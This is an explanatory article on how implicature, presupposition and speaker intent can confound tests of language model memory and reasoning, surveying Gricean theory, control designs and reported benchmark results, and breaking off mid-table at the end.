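# Implicature, presupposition and speaker intent as confounds in tests of language model understanding

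## What are implicature, presupposition and speaker intent, and how do they confound a test?

Pragmatics is the study of how context and speakers' aims shape what an utterance conveys. It developed between linguistics and the philosophy of language, and much of its vocabulary dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when philosophers began to work out in detail how people mean more than their words say. If a guest remarks that the room is cold, the host may well close the window, although the guest never mentioned it. The literal reading is what the words of a sentence commit the speaker to without added inference, in this case a claim about temperature. The pragmatic reading adds what a listener infers the speaker meant.

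The distinction matters for testing language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers usually test them with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Some benchmarks test logic or factual knowledge, while others test memory for a long conversation or theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others. Nearly all of them use ordinary sentences, so a model has to settle on a reading of the question before reasoning or recall can help it. When the literal and pragmatic readings differ, a model can lose a point solely because of the reading it chose.

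### Implicature

An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it, and can take back without contradiction. The philosopher Paul Grice coined the word, and his *Logic and Conversation* (1975), based on lectures at Harvard in 1967, is the classic account. He introduces the term with an example in which two people discuss a friend who now works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". The second speaker says only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but suggests something else, perhaps that he is the sort of person who gives in to temptation.

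Grice begins his explanation by observing that conversation is normally a joint effort with some accepted purpose. Participants expect one another to follow what he calls the cooperative principle, which roughly means contributing what that purpose requires at each stage. Under this principle are four groups of more specific maxims. Quantity requires speakers to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Quality requires them not to say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant", and Manner covers clarity, brevity and order. Grice points out that people have the same expectations when they cooperate without words. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

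Listeners keep assuming that a speaker is cooperative even when a remark seems uncooperative. They look for a belief that would make the remark cooperative, and if the speaker could expect them to find it, the speaker has implicated it. Grice gives a general pattern for this reasoning but does not apply it to the word "some", which has since become the standard example. Suppose a teacher who has just marked an exam tells a colleague, "Some of the students passed."

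1. The teacher has said that some students passed. On the literal reading "some" means "at least one", so the sentence would be true even if everybody had passed.
2. The colleague wants to know how the class did. "All of the students passed" would have told the colleague more, at no extra length.
3. Nothing suggests that the teacher is being uncooperative. By the first maxim of Quantity, then, the teacher would have said "all" if Quality had allowed it.
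4. Quality must have ruled it out. Either the teacher believes that "all" is false, or the teacher lacks the evidence for it.
5. The teacher marked every paper and so knows the results. That leaves the belief that not all of the students passed.
6. The teacher can expect the colleague to reason this way and has done nothing to prevent it. The teacher has therefore implicated "not all".

Linguists call this a scalar implicature, the inference from a weaker word that a stronger one does not apply. The inference depends on the fifth step, which is easy to skip. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This too is less than the questioner needs, but the natural conclusion is that the speaker does not know which town. When an answer gives too little information, the stronger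 claim may be false, or the speaker may not know whether it is true. The listener has to decide which, based on what the speaker is likely to know.

"Some" suggests "not all" in most settings. Grice calls this a generalized implicature, meaning one that a form of words normally carries without any special context. His example is "X is meeting a woman this evening", from which most listeners would gather that the woman is not X's wife, mother or sister. A particularized implicature depends on a specific context. Grice imagines a tutor who writes a reference for a candidate for a philosophy job and mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. The same praise in a letter to a language school would not suggest this.

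Speakers can cancel implicatures of either kind. The teacher can add, "In fact, all of them did," without contradicting anything. Context can also cancel an implicature, for instance when a speaker has made it plain that they will give no more information. Grice concludes that a statement may be true while its implicature is false, because the implicature comes from the act of saying the words and is not part of what they mean. Implicatures can also be indefinite. The remark about prison might convey that the friend is dishonest or that the colleagues are treacherous. Grice allows that the list of possible explanations may be endless, so a test item built on such a remark has no single correct paraphrase.

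Logicians had long noticed that "some", "or" and "if" seem to mean one thing in logic and another in conversation. Grice argued that it is broadly a mistake to think the meanings differ, and that the mistake comes from neglecting the conditions that govern conversation. On this view, the English words mean what the logical symbols mean, and the "not all" that "some" suggests comes from the conversation around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, later neo-Gricean theories modify Grice's maxims, and relevance theories replace them with a principle of efficient communication.

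### Presupposition and common ground

A presupposition is something an utterance takes for granted. "When did Ana stop smoking?" takes for granted that Ana smoked. Words and constructions that introduce presuppositions are called triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many, including verbs such as "know" and "stop", clauses that begin with "before" or "after", and definite descriptions such as "the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago", which presupposes that Trinidad and Tobago has a prime minister.

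The usual way to detect a presupposition is to embed the sentence in a larger one and check which implications remain. "Ana stopped smoking" implies both that she used to smoke and that she does not smoke now. If the sentence is turned into a denial ("Ana hasn't stopped smoking"), a question ("Has Ana stopped smoking?") or a condition ("If Ana has stopped smoking, she will feel better"), the first implication remains but the second disappears. This test distinguishes presuppositions from entailments, the ordinary logical consequences of a sentence, and cancellation distinguishes them from implicatures.

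| Kind of inference | Example | Survives denial and questioning? | Can the speaker take it back after a plain statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Ana stopped smoking": she does not smoke now | No | No |
| Presupposition | "Ana stopped smoking": she used to smoke | Yes | No |
| Implicature | "Some of the students passed": not all did | No | Yes |

The table describes typical behaviour, with exceptions. A speaker can deny the presupposition without sounding odd by saying "Ana hasn't stopped smoking, because she never smoked", whereas "Ana stopped smoking, but she never smoked" is incoherent.

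Philosophers have disagreed for a century about how to judge a sentence with a false presupposition. Bertrand Russell held that "The King of France is bald" is false, because it contains the false claim that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied that such a sentence may be neither true nor false. Anyone who writes a true-or-false question with a false presupposition sides with Russell, perhaps without noticing, by assuming that the sentence must be one or the other.

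The philosopher Robert Stalnaker moved the discussion of presupposition from sentences to speakers. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) writes that to presuppose something is to take it for granted as background that the participants in the conversation share. This background, the common ground, is what the participants take each other to know or accept, which is more than information that each of them happens to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the difference with a woman who emails two friends that she will be in town tomorrow. If she writes to each separately, both know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to them jointly, it becomes common ground.

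Stalnaker treats acceptance as weaker than belief. People can accept a claim as true during a conversation, for the sake of argument or to keep things simple, while privately doubting it. In his fuller definition, a claim is common ground when everyone in the group accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on.

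Speakers can presuppose things their listeners don't already know. In Stalnaker's example, a woman excuses herself from a meeting by saying "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Her colleague may not have known she had a sister, but accepts the presupposition without comment so that the conversation can go on. David Lewis named this accommodation. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) proposed that when someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects. Lewis remarked that this makes it surprisingly hard to say anything unacceptable for lack of a presupposition.

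The colleague accepts that the speaker has a sister because people normally know whether they have one, and because little depends on it. Stalnaker contrasts this with a case from Kai von Fintel (2000), in which a daughter tells her father that "my fiancé and I are moving to Seattle". The father will want to talk about the engagement first. Listeners let some presuppositions pass and challenge others, and their silence is weak evidence of what they believe. Similarly, a model that answers a question containing a false assumption may lack the relevant fact, or it may have the fact and answer without challenging the assumption.

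### Speaker intent

Speaker intent is what a speaker is trying to achieve with an utterance, and the grammar of a sentence is an unreliable guide to it. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question about ability, but at a dinner table it is a request. A guest who answers "Yes" and goes on eating has either missed the point or made a joke. Philosophers call such a request an indirect speech act, in which the speaker performs one act, here a request, by performing another, here a question. Searle (1979) writes in *Indirect speech acts* that the speaker in these cases means what the sentence says and also something more. According to a summary of the theory by the linguistics publisher John Benjamins, a request makes sense only if the speaker assumes that the listener can comply, so asking about that ability is a natural way to make the request.

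To make a request indirectly, a speaker must make the intention discernible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, for example by asking a question that is best explained as a request. A diner who comments on the fine weather while privately hoping for the salt has requested nothing, because no listener could be expected to infer that hope. Other cases are less clear. Someone who asks a smoker "Do you intend to quit?" may be suggesting that the smoker quit, or may only be revealing a hope. The philosopher Rod Bertolet argues that even the standard examples of indirect requests involve no second speech act, only a listener who infers from context what the speaker wants. The listener would pass the salt on either theory, but a test designer would have to choose between the theories to score an answer about whether the speaker made a request.

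### How a reading becomes a confound

A confound is a factor that changes a score without belonging to the ability under test. If a teacher reads out an arithmetic test in a noisy room, the marks depend partly on the pupils' hearing. Sentences that prompt pragmatic inference can confound a test of memory or logic in the same way, but they would be fair items in a test of pragmatic inference.

A benchmark of conversational memory might include a short exchange between two colleagues. A asks, "Did you finish the report and the slides?" and B replies, "I finished the report." The test question is whether B finished the slides, and the options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

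Suppose A asks whether B has finished the report and the slides, and B replies, "I finished the report." Most listeners in A's position would conclude that B had not finished the slides. B answered only part of the question, though B did the work and presumably knows whether the slides are ready. The remaining explanation is that B could not truthfully claim to have finished both. This is a particularized implicature, since "I finished the report" implies nothing about slides unless someone has asked about them. B could cancel it by adding, "and the slides too, actually."

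For the same reason, a careful reader can defend "cannot be determined". B makes a claim about the report and leaves the slides open. This would even be the better pragmatic reading if A had asked whether *the team* had finished both and a colleague of B's was in charge of the slides. B's reply would then resemble the answer about the South of France, because B might not know whether the slides were finished.

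Whoever writes the answer key has to choose between "no" and "cannot be determined", and people may reasonably disagree about which to choose. A model that reads pragmatically gets the point if the key is "no", and a model that reads literally gets it if the key is "cannot be determined". Either way, one model loses the point, even though both may have remembered the exchange perfectly.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose the benchmark has 100 questions. The conversation states the answer to 80 of them outright, and the other 20 work like the question about the slides. Model P always reads pragmatically and answers "no" to all 20. Model L always reads literally and answers "cannot be determined". P gets 64 of the 80 plain questions right and L gets 72, so L has the better memory.

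| | Correct on the 80 plain questions | Total out of 100, key "no" | Total out of 100, key "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 64 (80%) | 84 | 64 |
| Model L | 72 (90%) | 72 | 92 |

Under the key "no", P's score rises from 80 to 84 per cent and L's falls from 90 to 72, which puts the weaker memory 12 points ahead. A developer who saw only the totals might conclude that L forgets more than a quarter of what it reads, and might spend months improving the better of the two memories. Under the other key, L correctly ranks first, but its lead grows from 10 percentage points to 28.

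A model can also earn these points without interpreting B's reply in either way. Under the second key, a model that has lost track of the conversation and answers "cannot be determined" whenever it finds nothing would get full marks on the 20 questions. A model that answers "no" about anything B doesn't mention would get full marks under the first key. An experimenter who suspects this can add a control version of the item in which B states outright, "I finished the report but not the slides."

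Presupposition and speaker intent can confound a test based on the same exchange. The test question "When did B finish the slides?" presupposes that B finished them, so a model that replies "before the meeting" may have misremembered the conversation or merely accepted the presupposition. Speaker intent matters if the model plays B and has both files ready, and A is a manager who needs them by noon. "Did you finish the report and the slides?" is then very likely a request to send them. A model that replies "Yes, both" and attaches nothing would pass a test of accuracy, because the reply is true, but fail a test of helpfulness.

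## How can a test tell a misreading from a memory or reasoning failure?

To answer a question about a conversation, a model has to retain what the speakers said, interpret it, and solve the problem the question poses. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these steps failed, so researchers alter the test item and see which changes lead the model to answer correctly.

### A control for each step

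Suppose that near the start of a long transcript, A asks about the report and the slides, and B mentions only the report. The transcript ends with the test question, "A pays B £240 for each finished file, minus 15 per cent tax. How much does A owe B for these two files?" The answer key gives £204, following the pragmatic reading that the slides are unfinished. A model that answers £408 has counted both files, and one that answers £240 has probably left out the tax. "Cannot be determined" could again come from either a literal reading or forgetting B's reply.

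A recall question tests retention. The experimenter leaves the transcript unchanged and asks, "What did B reply when A asked about the report and the slides?" An explicit control tests interpretation by stating what the original only implies, so B's reply becomes "I finished the report but not the slides." To test problem-solving, the experimenter replaces the transcript with a full statement of the problem: "B has finished one file. A pays £240 per finished file, minus 15 per cent. How much does A owe?"

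| Recall question | Explicit control | Problem stated in full | Likely source of the original error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Interpretation: the model's reading differs from the answer key's |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Retention |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Problem-solving |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Using information from a long transcript, although the model can repeat it |

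Even the top row does not prove the model wrong, because the model's reading may be as defensible as the answer key's. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found many cases that fit the bottom row. They took short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge, and inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2 per cent.

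In one of their examples, the filler was 25,000 spaces. The problem set x1 to 100 and x2 equal to x1, then asked for x3, which was x2 plus 46. The model wrote that x2 was 100, then that it did not have the value of x2, and concluded that x3 could not be determined without more information. Someone who saw only that conclusion might mistake it for a cautious literal reading. The effect varied between models, and Gemini's score on school maths problems rose by 7.7 points with 7,500 spaces. All of these models are now old, so current ones may be less affected. But a correct answer to a recall question does not rule out an effect of length.

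A test can ask for an answer and the evidence for it together. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) had models give the line numbers that supported each answer. In one item, a line deep in a book mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. A model that answers "Stuart" but cites an irrelevant line may have guessed, while one that cites the right line but gives the wrong name suggests a failure of interpretation or reasoning. The researchers also checked that their two-fact questions were clear. At about 2,000 tokens, every frontier model they tested gave the right answer and the right lines at least 98 per cent of the time, so ambiguity cannot explain failures at greater length. They found that citing lines also helped models reason, so asking for evidence can change the performance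 being measured.

Sometimes a model has the information and could interpret it, but doesn't apply it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "I don't like jazz" and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. On restaurant questions asked 300 turns after the user had stated a preference, OpenAI's o1-preview respected it 14 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences raised the figure to 98 per cent, so o1-preview could evidently find the preference even when it didn't apply it. The same reminder left Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2 per cent, which suggests a different problem, probably in retrieval.

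### When implied wording and distance combine

The controls are more informative when combined. For example, an experimenter could write an explicit and an implied version of each item, and place the relevant remark either near the question or far from it.

| Accuracy (invented) | Near | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 95% | 80% |
| Implied | 70% | 45% |

Distance alone reduces accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent, which is 84 per cent of its original level. Implied wording alone reduces it to 74 per cent of that level. If the two effects were independent, accuracy with both would be about 59 per cent (95 × 0.84 × 0.74). It is actually 45 per cent, so each difficulty makes the other worse. One possible reason is that a hint is harder than a plain statement to find in a long transcript.

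This conclusion depends on what "independently" means. Many statistical methods multiply odds instead of success rates. At 95 per cent, the odds of success are 19 to 1. Distance alone divides them by 4.75, to 4 to 1, and implied wording alone reduces them to 2.33 to 1. Dividing 2.33 by 4.75 gives expected odds of 0.49 to 1 for both together, or 33 per cent, so 45 per cent is better than expected and the difficulties partly offset each other.

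Multiplying success rates fits the idea that a model must succeed at separate steps in turn, but an experimenter should choose the standard before seeing the results. Only a final figure below 33 per cent would show compounding by both standards. Chance could also explain the gap between 59 and 45. With 100 different questions in each cell, that gap is only about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence.

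Other invented results would point elsewhere:

| Explicit, near | Explicit, distant | Implied, near | Implied, distant | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 95% | 80% | Retention or use of long transcripts is the problem; implied wording does no harm |
| 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% | Interpretation is the problem, at any distance |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | The problem itself, or the answer format, is hard |
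| 95% | 80% | 70% | 59% | Two separate difficulties |
| 95% | 80% | 70% | 68% | Mostly the same questions fail for both reasons |

Zhao and colleagues' PrefEval benchmark comes close to this design. It presents each of 1,000 preferences in one explicit and two implied forms, up to about 100,000 tokens before the query. Models followed implied preferences less reliably than explicit ones even over short distances, though they differed in which implied form was harder.

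Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, and also found that scores fell as wording became more implicit and as conversations grew longer. But they compared explicit and implicit wording only at 37,000 tokens, and compared lengths only with the most implicit wording. Without scores for explicit wording in a short conversation, their results cannot show whether implicit wording lowers scores more in longer conversations. Length may also affect some tasks more than others. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports that irrelevant text reduced accuracy much more on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, than on the simpler SQuAD.

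### Minimal pairs and PragWorld

An explicit control and the original item are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one small respect. If a model answers them differently, the change in wording is the natural explanation. Linguists have long used such pairs to isolate the effect of a word or construction.

The difference can also lie outside the sentence of interest, such as in whether A's question mentions the slides. Arai and Ren do this in *DRInQ* by keeping a question's wording fixed while varying its context. Other researchers pair a loaded question with a direct one about the same fact, or rewrite a user's messages to state the user's intent.

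Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025), in *PRAGWORLD*, applied small alterations to whole dialogues. They started with 77 conversations from two existing datasets. One, GRICE, consists of computer-generated exchanges about where people and objects are, and the other, CICERO, has more natural conversations, such as a visit to the doctor. After each conversation comes a yes-or-no question. The researchers made seven kinds of change:

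- **Negation:** "he didn't" becomes "he did".
- **Substitution:** one person, object or place replaces another, so that "I left the watermelons there" becomes "I left the oranges there".
- **Swap:** two of them trade places in the dialogue.
- **Quantity:** "two are there" becomes "three are there".
- **Quantifier:** "all grapefruits" becomes "some grapefruits".
- **Connective:** "apples and oranges" becomes "apples or oranges".
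- **Odd information:** a birthday cake with fifty candles becomes one that changes colour whenever someone claps.

Some changes reverse the correct answer and others do not. The answer key follows the pragmatic reading, treating "some" as "not all" and "or" as "one but not both". A model that reads these words literally has no "cannot be determined" option to choose.

The benchmark has 500 handmade conversations, each reviewed by a second author, and another 2,114 from a partly automatic process in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote new dialogues. The main experiment tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and nine open models with 0.5 to 16 billion parameters, and a further experiment added four models with 32 to 72 billion. All are well behind today's best models. Under the main measure, robust accuracy, a model gets credit only if it answers the original and all its altered versions correctly.

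| Hand-made items | Original | Altered | Robust accuracy | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71% | 71% | 43% | 53% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 72% | 49% | 55% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 80% | 61% | 71% | 93% |

Robust accuracy is bound to be lower than the other scores because it requires a model to get a whole family of questions right. A model with an independent 80 per cent chance on each of five versions would get all five right only 33 per cent of the time. The altered dialogues were barely harder than the originals. The preference for "no", which raises scores whenever "no" is correct, is a more telling result.

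Part of that preference comes from one type of question. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all 57 questions of the form "Is Lucas sure about where the apples are?" wrongly when the correct answer was "yes", and all 33 correctly when it was "no". Those 57 errors are more than two-fifths of its 131 errors on hand-made questions whose answer was "yes". When people say plainly where something is, they usually imply that they are sure. The model may have required an explicit statement of certainty, in which case these errors came from misinterpretation rather than a memory failure.

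Vashistha and colleagues also tested recall. They cut off 15 of the original conversations at various points and asked 364 simple questions about the people and things mentioned. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 86 per cent correctly, Llama 3.1 8B 85 per cent, and Llama 3.2 1B 52 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the models make substantial memory errors. That conclusion fits the smallest models better than the larger ones, and the recall questions covered too few conversations to show what a model remembered when it failed a particular item.

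Training on the GPT-4 dialogues raised the robust accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 49 to 59 per cent. The researchers also switched off the layers of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, one at a time. Switching off some layers improved accuracy, most of all on dialogues with a changed "and" or "or". They attribute this to shortcuts the model had learned.

A further analysis tested whether anaphora explains the low scores. Anaphora is the use of words such as "he", "them" or "there" to refer back to something already mentioned. Errors were common even when the model did not have to resolve anaphora. It answered correctly in 72 of those 129 cases (56 per cent), and in 47 of the 71 cases that did require it (66 per cent).

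These counts cover only GPT-3.5 Turbo and 200 hand-made items from GRICE, although the paper gives the size of that set as 300. The model got 57 of the 129 cases without anaphora wrong, or 44.2 per cent. The paper describes all of these errors as misinterpreted referents, but the error rate doesn't show what caused them. The counts also don't show that anaphora helps, because the two groups contain different questions and the gap between them is small for samples of this size. A minimal pair would give better evidence, such as the same dialogue with "them" in one version and "the oranges" in the other.

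### Cancellation tests

A speaker can cancel an implicature, so an experimenter can check whether a model's interpretation changes in response. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 271 implicatures, each with a cancellation. In one item, a speaker asks, "Do you need help with anything?" and hears that C was looking for someone to do a certain job, which suggests that the speaker could help C. The reply then cancels that suggestion by adding, "Though they must be done by now."

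The test presents a proposed interpretation, with and without the cancelling remark, and the model labels it true or false. The test counts the implicature as recognised if the model gives "true" the higher probability, and the cancellation as recognised if that probability falls by any amount once the remark is added. A successful belief update requires both. For comparison, 90 people rated on a seven-point scale how likely the interpretations were.

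Recognition alone was weak evidence. The researchers removed the conversation and asked only about the interpretation, such as the claim that some but not all places tax people heavily. Llama 3.3 70B still accepted all 46 interpretations of "some" as "not all". GPT-5.4 with thinking (text the model generates for itself before answering) accepted 96 per cent without the conversation and 83 per cent with it. A model can evidently score well on such items because "not all" is usually plausible, whatever the speaker said.

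Cancellation is harder to fake, since the model must respond to the new remark. On invented two-line dialogues, GPT-5.4 with thinking made the full update in 76 per cent of cases, against 90 per cent for people. On 50 excerpts from real telephone conversations it managed 34 per cent, against 72. Dividing those 50 cases by step shows where the models fell short:

| Real conversations, out of 50 | Recognised the implicature | Also lowered it after cancellation |
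|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 36 |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking | 21 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 22 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 18 |

Qwen and GPT-5.4 lost most of their points by not accepting the implicature to begin with. Qwen nearly always lowered its confidence in the implicatures it had accepted, while Llama failed to do so in 12 of 30 cases. People also rejected the intended implicature in 11 of the 50, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings.

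The study also includes a control in which the follow-up explicitly cancels the implicature. On the real conversations, this raised Llama's recognition of cancellations from 60 to 84 per cent, but that of GPT-5.4 with thinking only from 36 to 50. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble with negation. Another explanation for the GPT models is that the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers, so if all ten rejected the implicature at the start, the probability could not fall. The control's wording may also matter, because "I'm not saying that you could help" withdraws a suggestion without stating that it is false.

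They checked whether text length might explain the results and found only weak links between length and the probabilities Llama 3.3 70B assigned, most of them indistinguishable from chance.

A model that passes a cancellation test may still not behave sensibly. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction-following task in which models could infer what a partner meant or ask for clarification at a small penalty. The models gave lower confidence ratings when the partner was unreliable, but did not use this to decide when to ask. Some asked too often regardless of the partner, and others guessed.

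### What else an explicit control changes

An explicit control should change only how much the reader must infer, but it almost always changes something else too. In PrefEval, an explicit preference is one sentence long, while one of the implied forms spreads over four to eight turns of dialogue. A model that does better on the explicit version may benefit from the plain wording, the shorter text or both.

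Word overlap is a more serious problem in long transcripts, because a passage is easier to find when it shares words with the question. The benchmark NoLiMa removes most of this overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a NoLiMa item in which the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. An explicit control such as "Yuki has been to Dresden" removes the need for an inference, but it also repeats the question's words. If accuracy rises with the control, the model may originally have had trouble with either the inference or finding the sentence.

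*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fell from 30.6 per cent on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens to 4.0 per cent at 32,000. On another question-answering task it fell only from 85.2 to 75.4 per cent. The tasks differ in more than word overlap, so the contrast only suggests that hints become hard to find faster than plain statements do. If they do, an experiment could produce the compounding in the two-by-two example even when the model correctly interprets every hint it finds.

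An experimenter can reduce these problems by padding the shorter version with neutral text and keeping the question's key words out of the explicit control. For example, B could say, "I finished the report, but the deck still needs work," which makes it clear that the slides are unfinished but avoids the word "slides". The recall question should be about the same item but asked in a separate run, because asking it first could fix the failure it is meant to detect. Du and colleagues found that having GPT-4o recite the relevant text before solving a problem improved its score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4 per cent.

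## How well do current models infer implied meaning when tested directly?

A misreading can explain a low score on a memory or logic test only if the model misreads implied meaning fairly often. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by showing models a short exchange and asking what the speaker meant. The best models now do about as well as people on short written exchanges, but weaker models still miss many hints. Results for natural conversation are less settled.

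### Early tests

In 2022 most models could barely tell an implied "yes" from an implied "no". *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested them on exchanges such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" followed by "I wore gloves". The researchers usually gave a model two versions of the text, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes", and checked which version the model assigned the higher probability. Models trained only to predict text scored between 51 and 61 per cent when given no sample questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an average of 86 per cent for people.

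Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, raised scores substantially when each example came with its own instruction. In the clearest comparison, a Cohere model given five sample questions scored 65 per cent before this fine-tuning and 75 per cent after it. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent without samples and 86.5 per cent with five worked examples of reasoning, which put it level with people. Some of the human errors were due to mistakes in the answer key or replies with more than one defensible reading, so even a careful reader would score below 100 per cent.

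*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) covers seven phenomena: deceit, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour, coherence between sentences, and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. In one item, two children fight in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." When the larger models missed the intended meaning, they tended to choose the literal one. They did worst on humour, irony and broken maxims.

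Removing the story lowered scores on irony the most for both models and people, as expected if both were using the context. But the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks when the researchers shuffled the story's words, so they may have been relying partly on its vocabulary and less on the events it described.

*PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), short for Pragmatics Understanding Benchmark, tested models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on 14 tasks with 28,000 items. In some tasks, a model had to interpret a figurative sentence with the help of a hint. The models' accuracy was about 20 points lower when the hint explained why the wrong answer was wrong than when it explained why the right one was right. Either hint should help a reader who understands it, and people's scores differed by only one point. On presuppositions, the best model scored about 15 points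 below people.

### Written scenes and television dialogue

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight newer models on 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. For each language, 165 items are short scenes from the materials that Hu and colleagues used, and 718 are yes-or-no exchanges from the dataset that Ruis and colleagues used. The other 60 are longer exchanges from a television comedy, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. They adapted the first two sets for Chinese readers, changing names and idioms where necessary, but chose the television dialogue separately in each language.

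In English, Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97.5 per cent on the constructed scenes and 86.4 per cent on the items derived from dialogue. Those averages cover different phenomena, however. Only the first includes metaphor and deceit, and only the second includes the yes-or-no exchanges. Humour, irony and broken maxims appear in both the constructed scenes and the television dialogue, which allows a fairer comparison:

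| Average for humour, irony and maxims | English, constructed | English, television | Chinese, constructed | Chinese, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 98.6% | 86.7% | 95.9% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 70.6% | 84.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 50.6% | 74.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.9% | 40.6% | 54.2% | 22.8% |
| All eight models | 65.1% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 47.8% |
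| Native speakers | – | 76.7% | – | 82.5% |

Every model did worse on television dialogue than on the constructed scenes, in both languages. The odds of a correct answer were about half as high after adjusting for model size, origin and prompt wording. Cao and colleagues suggest that longer dialogue requires a reader to combine information from several turns. Training data may also explain part of the gap, since the English scenes have been public since 2023 and models may have been trained on them.

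The human figures come from ten native speakers of each language at the University of Cambridge. Gemini outscored them by 10 points in English and 7.5 in Chinese, and DeepSeek nearly matched them in Chinese. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing in Chinese. The test had only 60 items per language, so Gemini's lead in English amounts to six questions, and the participants were told to give their first, natural interpretation.

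The humour items are also an odd measure of understanding, because the correct answer is the scriptwriters' punchline. In one, a man who has just broken up with his girlfriend asks what the bright side is, and the correct reply is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." People picked the scripted line 66 per cent of the time, and Gemini picked it 78 per cent of the time. The researchers shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names but kept the dialogue, so a model trained on the script might have memorised the line. Memorisation would help less with irony and maxims, where the researchers wrote the answer options themselves. Gemini also outscored people there, by 95 per cent to 85 on irony and 87 to 79 on maxims.

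Gemini scored 85.8 per cent on the yes-or-no exchanges in English, almost the same as the human average that Ruis and colleagues found on 600 of the same 718 items. Gemini's remaining errors on these exchanges may be due as much to doubtful items as to weaknesses in the model.

For some models, results in one language poorly predict results in another. The three Llama models scored 11 to 15 points lower in Chinese than in English across all tasks, while Gemini scored less than one point lower. The four models from Chinese developers averaged about three points higher in Chinese.

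### Literal readings and other mistakes

In the PILAPS items with four or five options, each wrong option represents a particular kind of mistake. In one item, Lenny asks his date, Bianka, where she lives, and she answers, "I live on the moon." The correct interpretation is that she doesn't want him to know her address. The other options include three of the four error types. The example of the fourth comes from an item in which a friend tells the winner of a race, "You are so slow!"

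| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | The reader takes the remark at face value | Bianka is an alien |
| Wrong-pragmatic | The reader looks for a hidden meaning but finds the wrong one | Bianka is not educated |
| Associative | The reader follows a loose connection with the scene | Bianka is trying to make Lenny angry |
| Non-sequitur | The reader chooses something unrelated to the speaker's aim | The winner needs a new computer |

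Literal answers made up 79 per cent of the models' errors on the constructed English scenes and 66 per cent on the Chinese ones. On television dialogue the share fell to about half, but it was still higher than people's for all three phenomena in both languages. The largest difference was on Chinese irony, where 76 per cent of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15 per cent of people's. But people made only 20 errors on those items, so their 15 per cent is three answers.

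A share of errors doesn't show how often a reader takes a remark literally, because a reader who makes few errors can have a high share. The published figures also allow a calculation of literal errors as a proportion of all answers:

| English television dialogue | All errors | Literal errors |
|---|---|---|
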